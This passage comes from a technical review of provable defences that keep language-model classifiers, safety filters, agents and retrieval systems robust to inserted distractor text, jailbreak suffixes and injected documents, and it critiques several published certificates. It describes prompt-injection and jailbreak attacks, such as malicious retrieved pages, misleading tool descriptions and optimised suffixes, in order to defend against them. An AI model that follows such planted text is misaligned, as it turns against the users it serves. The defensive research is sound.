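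On four text classification tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, AdaptDel and a more finely tuned variant raised the mean certified radius by over 50% on average, while clean accuracy fell by 0 to 2%. The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only about four or five more token edits.

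AdaptDel helps most when evidence is spread throughout a long text. It helps much less when a short question comes with a long irrelevant page, because the page raises the deletion rate and the question loses most of its words.

An alternative to deletion is to add noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. *Text-CRS* (2023) used this approach to certify robustness to word insertion, reordering and substitution. But the AdaptDel paper notes that such certificates typically do not cover any edit distance, so they may not cover even one arbitrary inserted token.

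### Two senses of "tight"

The insertion bound is tight, meaning that nobody could prove a better one from the same information. A model could behave normally on fragments of the clean input but give a wrong answer whenever its input contains even one distractor token. If none of the distractor's tokens also occur in the question, the correct answer's share after the insertion is then exactly p^r · μ. An evaluator who knows only μ cannot rule out this model, so no proof based on μ alone can guarantee a larger share.

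A bound can also be tight in the sense of being close to the system's true robustness. The insertion bound can be far below it, because real models often ignore irrelevant words. Suppose the deletion rate is 90%, μ is 0.99 and someone inserts a 60-token tool description. Almost every copy then contains part of the description. If the model still answers correctly on 90% of those copies, the correct answer wins with about 90% of the votes, but the certificate guarantees it only 0.2%.

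Measuring that 90% doesn't strengthen the certificate, because another description might do far more damage. A stronger proof would need a property of the model that holds for every possible distractor.

There is some evidence that smoothed models are more robust than their certificates guarantee. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks on their malware detector without limiting the number of edits. Four of the attacks made changes well beyond the certified distance, yet the smoothed detector resisted four of the six attacks better than the ordinary one did.

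Tests can also make a randomised system look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues let an attacker add a 20-token suffix to harmful requests and optimise it against the whole defended system. When the defence replaced random tokens before Llama-3-8B read each request, the model still refused 82% of them. Chen and colleagues think this figure is too optimistic because the randomness disrupts the attacker's search, and 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means.

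### Knapsack bounds

Knapsack bounds come from the packing problem that Chen and colleagues use to find the worst base model for a given vote share and type of noise. Packing the copies in order of probability ratio gives the exact worst case if the packing can include a fraction of a copy.

A model that outputs only yes or no cannot split a copy in this way, so the calculation becomes a 0–1 knapsack problem. Solving it can give a slightly better bound but may take exponential time. Chen and colleagues use the fractional version in all their experiments.

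The possible copies are far too numerous to list, so those with the same likelihood ratio are grouped together. Masking gives only two groups, but replacing tokens with random words gives more, because a copy of the original text may happen to contain the attacker's word. The resulting bound is at least as strong as the masking bound at the same vote share, provided the chance of replacing a token isn't extremely high. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the coincidence is so rare that the gain is tiny.

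Chen and colleagues tested their GPT-4o detector on 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, randomly replacing each token with 10% probability. The average radius was 2.02 tokens, which covers substitutions but not insertions.

With so little noise, an ordinary majority vote could not certify even one changed token, because the token would remain visible in 90% of copies. The detector avoids this problem by labelling a request harmful if its smoothed harmfulness score reaches just 0.000046, equivalent to flagging about one copy in 22,000. To certify two changed tokens, it then needs to flag slightly more than 99% of the copies of the original request. When Chen and colleagues recalculated a sample of their results with a threshold of 0.1, the average radius fell to zero.

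The low threshold suits a detector when missing a harmful request is worse than raising a false alarm. It makes no sense for an agent choosing between two booking tools, since both tools could easily pass it at once. The low threshold also depends on the detector almost never flagging a copy of a harmless request. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary questions from a chat benchmark, and they caution that this is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

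A different test, with Llama-3-8B as the detector and a 25% chance of replacing each token, gave an average radius of 6.41 tokens. Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed, appended 20 repetitions of a padding string, and applied noise to everything after the fixed tokens. The radius counts only substitutions within that noisy region, so it does not mean that the detector can withstand any six-token suffix.

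In the same test, the average radius for masking was 3.87 tokens at a 10% masking rate, 6.57 at 25% and 12.35 at 50%. With the threshold of 0.000046, even a perfect detector could reach only 4, 7 and 14 tokens at those rates. At 100% the radius is infinite, because the detector reads only the first ten tokens and nothing after them can affect its decision. Chen and colleagues warn that such a result can mislead, because a short suffix may change the meaning of the whole request.

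A small radius for substitutions can also reflect the task. Changing one word can turn "he likes cats" into "he hates cats", and a good classifier should then change its answer. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that the AdvBench requests stay harmful under any change to about 2.12 tokens on average, so a certified radius of 2.02 leaves little room for improvement. But when irrelevant text is inserted without changing the task, the right answer stays the same however long the text is, so a small radius comes entirely from the method.

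Chen and colleagues tested longer inputs by repeating each request several times. With five repetitions and a 25% chance of replacement, Llama-3-8B's average radius rose from 1.06 to 6.62 tokens. Their estimate of how many changes could be made without losing the meaning rose more, from 2.12 to 14.60. They attribute most of the growing gap between the two to the smoothing, which is as likely to replace an essential word as any other.

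### Checking every possible erasure

An older method avoids the exponential decay by not using voting. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed this method, called erase-and-check. It protects a safety filter, which labels prompts as harmful or safe, against attackers who add text to disguise a harmful prompt.

For an added suffix, the procedure works as follows:

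1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two tokens, and so on up to a chosen limit.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt, so the procedure always catches any prompt that the filter would have caught without the suffix. Its certified accuracy on harmful prompts equals the filter's ordinary accuracy on them and doesn't fall as the suffix grows, up to the limit. With Llama 2 as the filter, that accuracy was 92%. With a limit of 20 tokens, the procedure also labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly.

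The computation this guarantee requires depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The table gives the number of checks for a 60-token input when the attacker may have added up to 20 of those tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Checks needed | Largest limit tested with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 30 tokens |
| In one block anywhere | About 1,000 | 12 tokens |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 10^15 | 3 tokens |

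Every extra check is also another chance to flag a safe prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged one version in 1,000, independently, 1,000 checks would raise a false alarm on about 63% of safe prompts. The real rate should be lower because mistakes on similar versions tend to occur together, but Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts did fall faster for blocks than for suffixes. DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues trained on safe prompts with parts erased, did better, labelling 98.3% of safe prompts correctly even with blocks of up to 30 tokens.

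The guarantee covers only attempts to make a harmful prompt look safe. An attacker may also be able to make a safe prompt look harmful, but Kumar and colleagues leave this case out because users have little reason to get their own requests refused. An agent that reads web pages cannot rely on this assumption, since a page's owner may want the agent to refuse a booking with a competitor.

In tool choice, no action should be chosen just because one erased version of the input leads to it. An agent could check every erased version and act only if they all led to the same action. If the distractor fell within the erasure limit, one version would be the clean input, so any action the agent took would match the one it would choose from the clean input. But the agent would refuse to act whenever erasing an essential word changed the action, which would happen often.

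### Leaving trusted text intact

Much of the damage from deletion comes from losing the user's question. If the question comes from a trusted source, smoothing can keep it intact and delete tokens only from the untrusted text. The bound is still p^r · μ, but every copy now contains the question, so a deletion rate of 99% no longer forces μ down to one third.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use this idea in a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method preserves the system's instructions and formatting. It treats all other tokens as the payload and shows the model only a random subset of them, at their original positions. It also trains the model to cope with missing words. In their setting the attacker is the user, so the user's request is part of the payload. In an agent that reads web pages,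 the request could be trusted and preserved along with the instructions, with the pages as the payload.

The proof assumes that the attacker can only substitute tokens in the payload. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. As with word removal, the original lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ), twice the probability that a copy contains a changed token. Cheng and colleagues derive this condition correctly, but their theorem and algorithm only require the lead to exceed 1 − 2ρ.

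The weaker condition can certify an answer that an attacker can flip. Suppose the method keeps each payload token in 70% of copies, and the model gives the same answer on every copy of the clean input but always answers wrongly when one particular token is present. If an attacker substitutes that token into the payload, it appears in 70% of copies and the wrong answer wins. With ρ at 0.3, the weaker condition requires a lead of 0.4, so it certifies the original answer, which has a lead of 1. The correct condition does not certify it, because it requires a lead of 1.4 and no lead can exceed 1.

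The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the correct condition allows, even with a unanimous vote. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Share of payload kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
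| 50% | 15 tokens | 0 tokens | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 tokens | 0 tokens | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the payload, but at that setting the proof does not guarantee that the answer stays the same if even one token changes. Extending the guarantee to several changed tokens requires hiding about 90% of the payload, which halves the accuracy.

Protecting trusted text is still a sound idea if two conditions hold. First, software outside the model must record which text is trusted, and attackers must be unable to write any of that text. Second, the model must manage with very little of the untrusted text, which is hard because an agent usually opens a web page to get something from it. If a room's price appears on the page only once, as a single token, a 99% deletion rate leaves it visible in only one copy in a hundred. Some systems delete whole retrieved documents instead,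 which keeps the remaining ones readable.

### Measuring how far each token moves

A certificate that counts tokens treats every substitution as equally serious. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) also measures how far each changed token moves in embedding space. Replacing "room" with "rooms" is normally a much smaller change than replacing it with "invoice". The method selects a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Delattre and colleagues also combine discrete and continuous noise, but for inputs that contain both text and images.

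To cover an added suffix, the method pads the input with dummy tokens, then treats the suffix as a replacement for the padding. The guarantee assumes a fixed total length, so it doesn't cover a suffix longer than the padding. The finer measure should help most with small wording changes. It may help only a little with long insertions, because a distracting paragraph would replace the dummy tokens with unrelated words, whose embeddings may be far from the padding's.

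## Ways to obtain larger certificates and what each costs

The size of a smoothing certificate depends on how often the base model gives the winning answer on altered copies of the input, and how often those copies contain any of the attacker's text. A developer can make the winning answer more frequent by repairing each copy before the model answers, or by training the model on altered inputs. Other methods change the guarantee instead, either by assuming that attacks are fragile or by limiting mistakes only on average.

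### Repairing the altered text

Language models can often guess missing words, and *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability to improve word masking. Its method, SelfDenoise, masks random words in each copy, then uses the same model to fill in the blanks and produce an answer. When most of the words are missing, the model may fill the blanks in a way that changes the meaning, so the method drops the blanks and uses only the remaining words.

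This repair keeps the proof valid because the model fills in the blanks without seeing the masked words. If a copy of the original text and a copy of the attacked text match after masking, they still match after repair. The repair and answering steps together form a new base model, and the smoothing proof holds for any base model.

Repair cannot change how often the attacker's words are left unmasked, which limits how much it can increase the certified radius. In the earlier example of a 100-token email, each copy keeps five tokens. If repair raises the lower bound on the vote share from 0.70 to 0.80, the radius increases from four rewritten tokens to six. Even a unanimous vote would increase it only to 12 tokens.

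Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, an early open model. With 5% of the words changed, repair raised certified accuracy over masking alone by 11.5% on film reviews and 26.3% on news topics. These are probably relative gains, like the other percentages in the paper, so the gains in percentage points would be smaller. Clean accuracy on film reviews was 89% for the plain model, 84% with masking alone and 90% with repair. On news topics it was 85%, 82% and 84%. Each copy that the model repairs requires an extra model call.

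The certified figures are probably somewhat too high, because the method uses the same shortcut as Zeng and colleagues for the effect of changed words. The paper also suggests trying several masking rates on each input, but the proof requires a fixed rate, since an attacked input could otherwise lead the system to choose a different one.

An agent may gain less from repair than a topic classifier does. If masking hides a budget of £200, the model can fill in a plausible sum but cannot recover the right one.

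Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use a cheaper form of repair:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The system makes 1,000 copies, replacing random words with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. A language model answers each remaining copy, and the majority answer wins.

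Choosing synonyms without a model call made the process about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. The table shows the average radii, measured in words, that the paper reports for GPT-3.5. All three methods used the ranking step.

| Task | Masking alone | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| News topic | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

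For a different model, the paper reports clean accuracy of 91.0% on film reviews and 84.3% on news topics, both slightly higher than SelfDenoise's.

However, CluCERT's repair breaks the proof, because the masking argument requires that a hidden word has no influence on the copy, and a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "cheap" to "expensive", a copy that replaces the attacker's word may contain "costly". The ranking step has a related flaw, because the radius counts changes to the shortened text but the attacker edits the full text. Changing one word in the full text could alter the ranking and so change many of the words that the system keeps.

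Discarding copies can reverse the result. Suppose the 1,000 copies fall into five groups of 200, and the system keeps one group, whose votes are unanimous. The system then certifies the answer as if nearly every copy supported it. But if an attacker's words appear in 230 copies, those copies could form a new largest group, and the system would count only their votes.

The paper also multiplies Δ, the largest shift an attack can cause in a vote share, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that represents the stability of the repair. At γ = 0 no attack could change a vote, so a developer would have to prove that a low value is justified.

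CluCERT's radii therefore measure stability under synonym changes and do not guarantee anything about attacks. In tests, the method reduced the success rate of TextBugger, an attack that makes small changes to words and spelling, to 41.3% on film reviews, compared with 52.3% for masking alone. To keep the proof as well, a system would have to repair each masked copy separately, without using the original text, and count every copy's vote.

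### Training the model on the noise

Training on altered inputs, as Zeng and colleagues did, doesn't affect the proof as long as the deployed system uses the trained model. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much such training matters for larger language models that classify records of network traffic, a much narrower task than an agent's work.

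Each record lists numbers such as packet counts and header sizes. The system adds Gaussian noise to some of these numbers and writes the record out as a prompt, and the model names the type of traffic. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has four traffic types and 25 features, and the system adds noise only to the 14 features that a remote attacker directly controls. Li tripled the training data by adding two noisy copies of every record.

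On this dataset, noise training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.05 from 20.6% to 76% for LLaMA3-8B and from 14.4% to 68% for Qwen3-8B. Without noise training, both models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Noise training reduced accuracy only slightly. The models' clean accuracy was about 84% before it, and the smoothed version of LLaMA3-8B scored 82% afterwards.

The training noise has to match the noise used for certification. When Li put noise on all 25 features for certification but kept the LLaMA3-8B model trained with noise on 14, certified accuracy fell to 4%, and the system abstained on 68% of records. A model trained with noise on all 25 features reached 57% certified accuracy.

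The right amount of training noise also varies by dataset. On a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, LLaMA3-8B had a certified accuracy of 4% when trained with two noisy copies per record and 76% with four. On CIC-IDS-2018, going from two copies to four lowered its certified accuracy from 76% to 61%.

These certificates also don't cover an easy attack, which is flipping a flag in a record. Li scales each flag to 0 or 1, so one flip is a change of size 1, more than twice the largest radius that the system can certify at this noise level. A real attacker can set the flags freely, but Li treats the certificate as conservative here because an attacker limited to a change of 0.15 could not flip one.

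For agents, noise training requires examples with known answers and access to the model's weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service. Li found that each dataset needed its own fine-tuning, so the method suits a fixed decision, such as whether an email contains a booking request, better than an assistant that gets a new kind of task every day.

### Assuming that attacks are fragile

Some certificates cover long attacks with only about ten copies of a prompt, because they assume that small changes to an attack will break it. SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) protects against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. It randomly changes a share of the characters in each copy, gets a reply to each, and refuses if most of the replies do.

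The guarantee covers an attacker who appends a suffix to a harmful request, and it assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change. If a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix and the defense changes 24 characters in each copy, about 98% of copies will have at least six changed characters in the suffix. If k is 6, at least that share of copies will lead to a refusal, and a vote among ten copies is almost certain to refuse.

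Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and found that it fails. They used near-gibberish suffixes that a search program had optimised against the model. On Llama 2, the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but the fitted curve levelled off at 1.3% rather than zero.

They propose a weaker assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. The probability that a single copy leads to a refusal is then at least

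(1 − ε) × P(at least k suffix characters change)

With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.93 in the example above. A vote of ten copies would then refuse more than 99.99% of the time.

That figure is too optimistic if ε is an average over many attacks, which is how the paper estimates it. The formula requires the value of ε for the particular suffix in the prompt. Suppose 95% of suffixes fail after any six changes and 5% still work. The average success rate is 5%, as required, but the defence fails on one attack in 20, however many copies it uses. An attacker could also search for suffixes that still work after these changes. The paper rules this out by assuming that attackers do not adapt to the defence.

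The assumption fits distractors poorly. Changing a tenth of the characters might turn "official tool for all reservations" into "offic1al tool for all reservatpons", which a language model can still read easily, and an irrelevant conference programme would remain just as readable. But one changed character can turn a £200 budget into £700, so the noise may harm the task more than it weakens the distractor.

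Results for jailbreaks written in fluent English support the same conclusion. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares SmoothLLM with its own method, DR-Smoothing, which alters each copy of the prompt and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. The table gives results for two older open models, and its last column is the score on a test of following ordinary instructions.

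| Model and defence | Gibberish attacks that succeed | Fluent attacks that succeed | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 95.2% | 98% | 38.1% |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Vicuna, DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 19.4% | 32% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5, DR-Smoothing | 1.0% | 10% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM stopped most gibberish attacks on Vicuna but only about half of the fluent ones, and it roughly halved both models' scores on ordinary instructions. In one example from the paper, SmoothLLM removed the word "all" from a request for a letter entirely in lowercase, and the model's letter contained capitals. Repairing the altered requests recovered most of the lost performance.

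Lin and colleagues also derive a condition for the vote to succeed. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy leads to a refusal, N the number of copies, and δ the acceptable chance that the vote fails. It is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

With ten copies and δ = 0.05, α has to be at least 0.89. The paper calls this bound tight, but an exact binomial calculation requires only about 0.70. With two copies, which the paper recommends for speed, α would have to exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this confidence level.

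More importantly, the proof doesn't show that α is high for a new attack. The paper assumes that α rises at or above a fixed rate as more of the prompt changes. That rate could be close to zero for a fluent distractor.

Even a valid guarantee of refusal would be of little use to someone booking a room, who needs the right booking. With DR-Smoothing, for example, the model answers the original, unaltered request if the vote is to accept it. A harmless booking request would pass the vote, so the model would read the rival tool's description as written.

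### What the extra model calls cost

Most certificates that avoid such assumptions need many more copies. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), the computation required has limited most evaluations of smoothing for images to 1,000 pictures or fewer.

Each decision an agent makes takes time and money. The table shows the totals for a run of 50 decisions, assuming that a model call takes one second and costs one cent.

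| Copies per decision | Model calls | Time if run one after another | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 50 | 50 seconds | $0.50 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1.4 hours | $50 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 14 hours | $500 |
| 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 58 days | $50,000 |

Running the copies in parallel cuts the waiting time but not the number of calls. Deleting most of the tokens shortens each copy, so each takes less compute to process. Repairing each copy with a language model, as SelfDenoise does, can double the number of calls.

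For text, paying for more samples often enlarges the certificate very little. Suppose smoothing deletes 95% of tokens and the model answers every copy correctly. At 99.9% confidence, 100 copies certify robustness to 12 inserted tokens, 1,000 copies to 13, and 100,000 copies still to 13. In Li's experiments, going from 200 copies to 1,000 raised certified accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

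Close votes require more copies to certify. If the true vote share is 0.55 and the certificate requires more than 0.50, even a 50% chance of certifying the answer takes nearly 1,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work that varies the number of copies during certification. This can save calls on easy decisions, but the confidence calculation has to account for the stopping rule.

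### Limiting mistakes only on average

Proxy certificates, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, save model calls by giving up the guarantee for each input. The method works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred typical inputs, without labels, and run the full certificate on each.
2. Set aside the inputs that the full certificate approves, since an attack within the radius cannot change their answers.
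3. For the rest, find the lowest confidence threshold at which a cheap test rarely approves them. The test checks the model's confidence on one noisy copy.
4. In use, choose the answer by a vote of 50 copies and approve it if the cheap test passes on one more.

Using the proxy takes 51 calls per decision instead of about 2,000, so a run of 50 decisions takes 2,550 calls. It guarantees that, on average over future inputs, an attack both changes the answer and gets the changed answer approved no more than 5% of the time. On ImageNet, replacing the full certificate with the proxy lowered certified accuracy from 56.1% to 48.5% at radius 0.14 and from 47.6% to 28.0% at radius 0.5.

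The system can also run the full certificate whenever the test that uses fewer calls rejects an answer. This recovers the lost approvals but raises the average to 829 calls per input at radius 0.14. *RRISE* (2026) describes another shortcut, a network trained to predict the result of the vote, with a calibration step to keep its errors within a stated limit.

The 5% limit applies to the overall average, so some types of input can have much higher error rates. In a test on small images at radius 0.12, about 6% of the images the proxy approved had not been approved by the full certificate. For cats and deer, the figure was about 12%. An agent's payments could likewise have a much higher error rate than its searches.

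Zargarbashi and colleagues also report results for classifying news text by topic with deletion smoothing. Certified accuracy for one inserted token was 66.3% with the proxy and 84.7% with the full certificate. For three tokens the figures were 23.5% and 60.3%, and for five they were 4.5% and 14.5%.

The proxy results do not support a guarantee against insertion, because the paper swaps the formulas for insertion and deletion. It says that inserting r tokens can raise the approval rate by a factor of at most 1/p^r, where p is the deletion rate, but that limit applies when an attacker removes tokens. Suppose the proxy test never approves a copy of the clean input but always approves a copy that contains one particular token. If an attacker inserts that token, the paper's formula gives an approval rate of zero. With a deletion rate of 90%, the token survives in 10% of copies, so the actual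 approval rate is 10%.

With the correct formula, this procedure could approve answers only if the chance that at least one inserted token survives were below 5%. For five inserted tokens, that requires a deletion rate of about 99%, which is too high for a short question.

Even with that error fixed, an average guarantee would suit agents poorly. If someone attacked all 50 decisions in a run, a 5% limit would allow an average of 2.5 wrongly approved decisions. The limit also assumes that the inputs, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. An agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions, so one misleading page can change what the agent reads next.

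## Certifying answers when some retrieved documents are distractors

A certificate that counts tokens rarely covers even one paragraph of distracting text. For an agent that reads search results, a certificate can count documents instead, so a misleading page of 2,000 words counts the same as a misleading sentence. The usual setting is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component called the retriever finds the k documents that best match a question, and a language model answers from them. Ordinary RAG joins the documents into one long input, so a single malicious document can change how the model treats the others, for example by containing an instruction to ignore them.

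*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that uses a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate. The model writes a separate answer from each document, and the system then combines the answers. One bad document can therefore spoil only one answer, and RobustRAG limits how much that answer can affect the final result.

### The vote-margin proof

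The proof is simplest when the answer comes from a fixed list, such as four rooms available to book. Each document then counts as one vote, or none if the model finds nothing relevant in it.

Suppose the winning answer has W votes and no other answer has more than R. An attacker adds k′ documents. Each casts at most one vote, and it cannot change the other votes because the model never reads it alongside another document. The attacker does best by giving all k′ votes to the runner-up, which then has R + k′. The winner still has W, so the result stands whenever

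W − R > k′

With six votes against two, the vote margin is four and the certificate covers three injected documents. A fourth could force a tie.

The guarantee holds whatever the injected documents contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. It also requires no random copies or confidence level, as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same document.

If the retriever returns a fixed number of documents, each injected document pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. The evaluator therefore removes the last k′ genuine documents and applies the test to the remaining votes. An attacker who can rewrite existing documents is more dangerous because each rewrite can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the original margin must exceed 2k′.

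A deployed system receives the documents only after any attack, but the same arithmetic applies. If the winner's margin among those documents exceeds k′, removing any k′ of them leaves the winner unchanged, so the malicious documents cannot have decided the vote. The winner may still be wrong if the other documents are wrong.

### Combining answers in free text

Most questions have no fixed list of answers. "£180" and "The room costs £180 for the afternoon" agree, but a simple vote would count them as different. RobustRAG's first solution is to vote on keywords:

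1. The model answers from each document, or replies "I don't know" if the document has nothing relevant.
2. Software extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. The system keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold μ.
4. The model answers the question again from these keywords, without seeing the documents.

The threshold is μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3.

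To certify an answer, the evaluator works out which keywords an attacker could add or remove. Let j be the number of injected documents that produce an answer, from 0 to k′. Each of these answers counts towards n and can add one to a keyword's count.

| Keyword's count in the genuine answers | Result |
|---|---|
| μ or more | Always kept |
| At least μ − j but below μ | Kept only if the attacker chooses |
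| Below μ − j | Never kept |

Suppose a system answers a question about the price of a room once from each of eight documents, seven genuine and one injected. The threshold μ is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least two answers. "£180" appears in five of the genuine answers, so it stays whatever the injected document contains. "Projector" appears in one genuine answer, so it stays only if the answer from the injected document also includes it. The system drops "£540" because it appears only in the answer from the injected document.

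The evaluator runs the last step with and without the keyword "projector" and takes the worse result as the guarantee. Each additional keyword the attacker controls doubles the number of runs, and RobustRAG does not certify an answer if there are more than 15 such keywords.

The published procedure could certify an answer it shouldn't when few documents produce answers. With four genuine answers and one injected answer, μ falls to 1 and every keyword survives, including "£540". The attacker can then put any word into the final prompt. But the procedure tests only keywords that appear in the genuine answers, so it could certify "£180" without testing "£540". A sound version would not certify any answer when μ is no greater than j. The effect on the published results may be small, since Xiang and colleagues report the same certified accuracy with α at 0.3, and at that setting the problem arises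 only with one or two genuine answers.

RobustRAG's second method, decoding aggregation, loses less information in long answers. It writes the answer one token at a time. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each document separately, and the system adds up the probabilities. A document can add at most 1 to any token's total, so k′ injected documents cannot overturn a lead of more than k′.

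For long answers, the system sets a threshold η. If the gap between the two leading tokens is within η, it uses the token that the model would write without any documents. When an attacker could push the gap above or below η, the evaluator has to follow both continuations. In some tests on writing biographies, this produced over 1,000 possible texts, and Xiang and colleagues scored a random 100 of them. Those results are estimates, since the texts they skipped may include a worse one.

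### What RobustRAG can certify

The main tests used ten Google Search results per question and one injected document (k = 10, k′ = 1), and the model read each document separately. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model that is now well out of date, on 100 questions from each dataset.

| Task | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 81% | 71% |
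| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Decoding | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Keywords | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Decoding | 62% | 29% |

On the short-answer version of RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, ordinary RAG had 69% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy. RobustRAG's keyword method added a guarantee for 38 of the 100 questions without lowering clean accuracy. With so few questions, the 95% interval for certified accuracy is about 28% to 48%. Answers counted as correct if they contained the reference answer, so "£180 or £540" would have passed if either amount was the reference answer.

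Certified accuracy was much higher for multiple choice than for short answers on the same dataset. This is encouraging for agents, because choosing a room or a tool from a short list is more like answering a multiple-choice question than like writing free text.

Xiang and colleagues also tried two attacks, one that planted instructions and one that planted false facts. On RealtimeQA, the keyword method scored 72% under both attacks, while ordinary RAG fell to 5% and 16%. The keyword method's worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the certified 38% and the 72% measured under these attacks.

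Certified accuracy falls as the attacker adds more documents. On the multiple-choice task, it was above 50% with three malicious documents out of ten, but zero with five. Rewriting was harder to withstand than injection. When the attacker could rewrite any one of the ten documents, certified accuracy for the keyword method fell from 38% to 28%.

A developer can let the model read several documents at a time, which gives it more context but leaves fewer votes. With groups of three, ten documents make four groups. One injected document spoils one group, and the other three can still outvote it. Two injected documents can spoil two groups, and the remaining two cannot outvote them. Groups of five leave only two votes, so a single injected document can force a tie. In the tests, groups of three removed the seven-point loss in clean accuracy that decoding aggregation had caused on RealtimeQA,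 but lowered certified accuracy.

RobustRAG adds little computation compared with smoothing. Each call reads only one document, so it took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

### How irrelevant documents use up the guarantee

The certificate limits how many documents the attacker can add, but the margin also depends on the documents already there, many of which may not help. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found that an average of 26% of search results contained the correct answer word for word for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA.

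Suppose three of ten documents give the right price for a room and the other seven are irrelevant. If the model replies "I don't know" to all seven, the right answer wins by three votes to none. If it misreads some of them and takes the same wrong price from each, the margin shrinks.

| Irrelevant documents that produce the same wrong answer | Vote | Margin | Extra malicious documents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
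| 0 | 3 to 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 to 3 | 0 | No certificate |

In the last row, the guarantee is lost even without an attacker. Three documents that led to three different wrong prices would do less harm, because the right answer would still have a margin of two. The most damaging irrelevant documents are therefore those that suggest the same plausible mistake, such as three old price lists.

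A model that abstains reliably can raise certified accuracy even if its clean accuracy stays the same. But abstaining too often lowers the margin, because fewer useful documents then contribute votes.

Isolation has another drawback when no single document contains the whole answer. If one page lists room prices and another lists the afternoons each room is free, the model cannot choose a room from either page alone. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one document could answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into simpler questions. An agent would then need a certificate for each simpler question.

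### Deleting whole documents at random

Randomised smoothing can delete whole documents instead of tokens, which leaves the question intact. For each copy of the input, it deletes each document independently with probability p, and the model reads the remaining documents together.

Suppose s of the documents each contain the full answer, and the model abstains if none of them remains. An attacker inserts one distractor. In the worst case, every copy that contains the distractor gives the attacker's answer, whatever else it contains. The copies then divide as follows:

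- The distractor remains in a share 1 − p of the copies, which all vote for the wrong answer.
- The distractor is gone and at least one supporting document remains in a share p(1 − p^s), which vote for the right answer.
- The distractor and all the supporting documents are gone in the rest, which abstain.

The right answer is certain to win only if

p(1 − p^s) > 1 − p

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

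p + p² + … + p^s > 1

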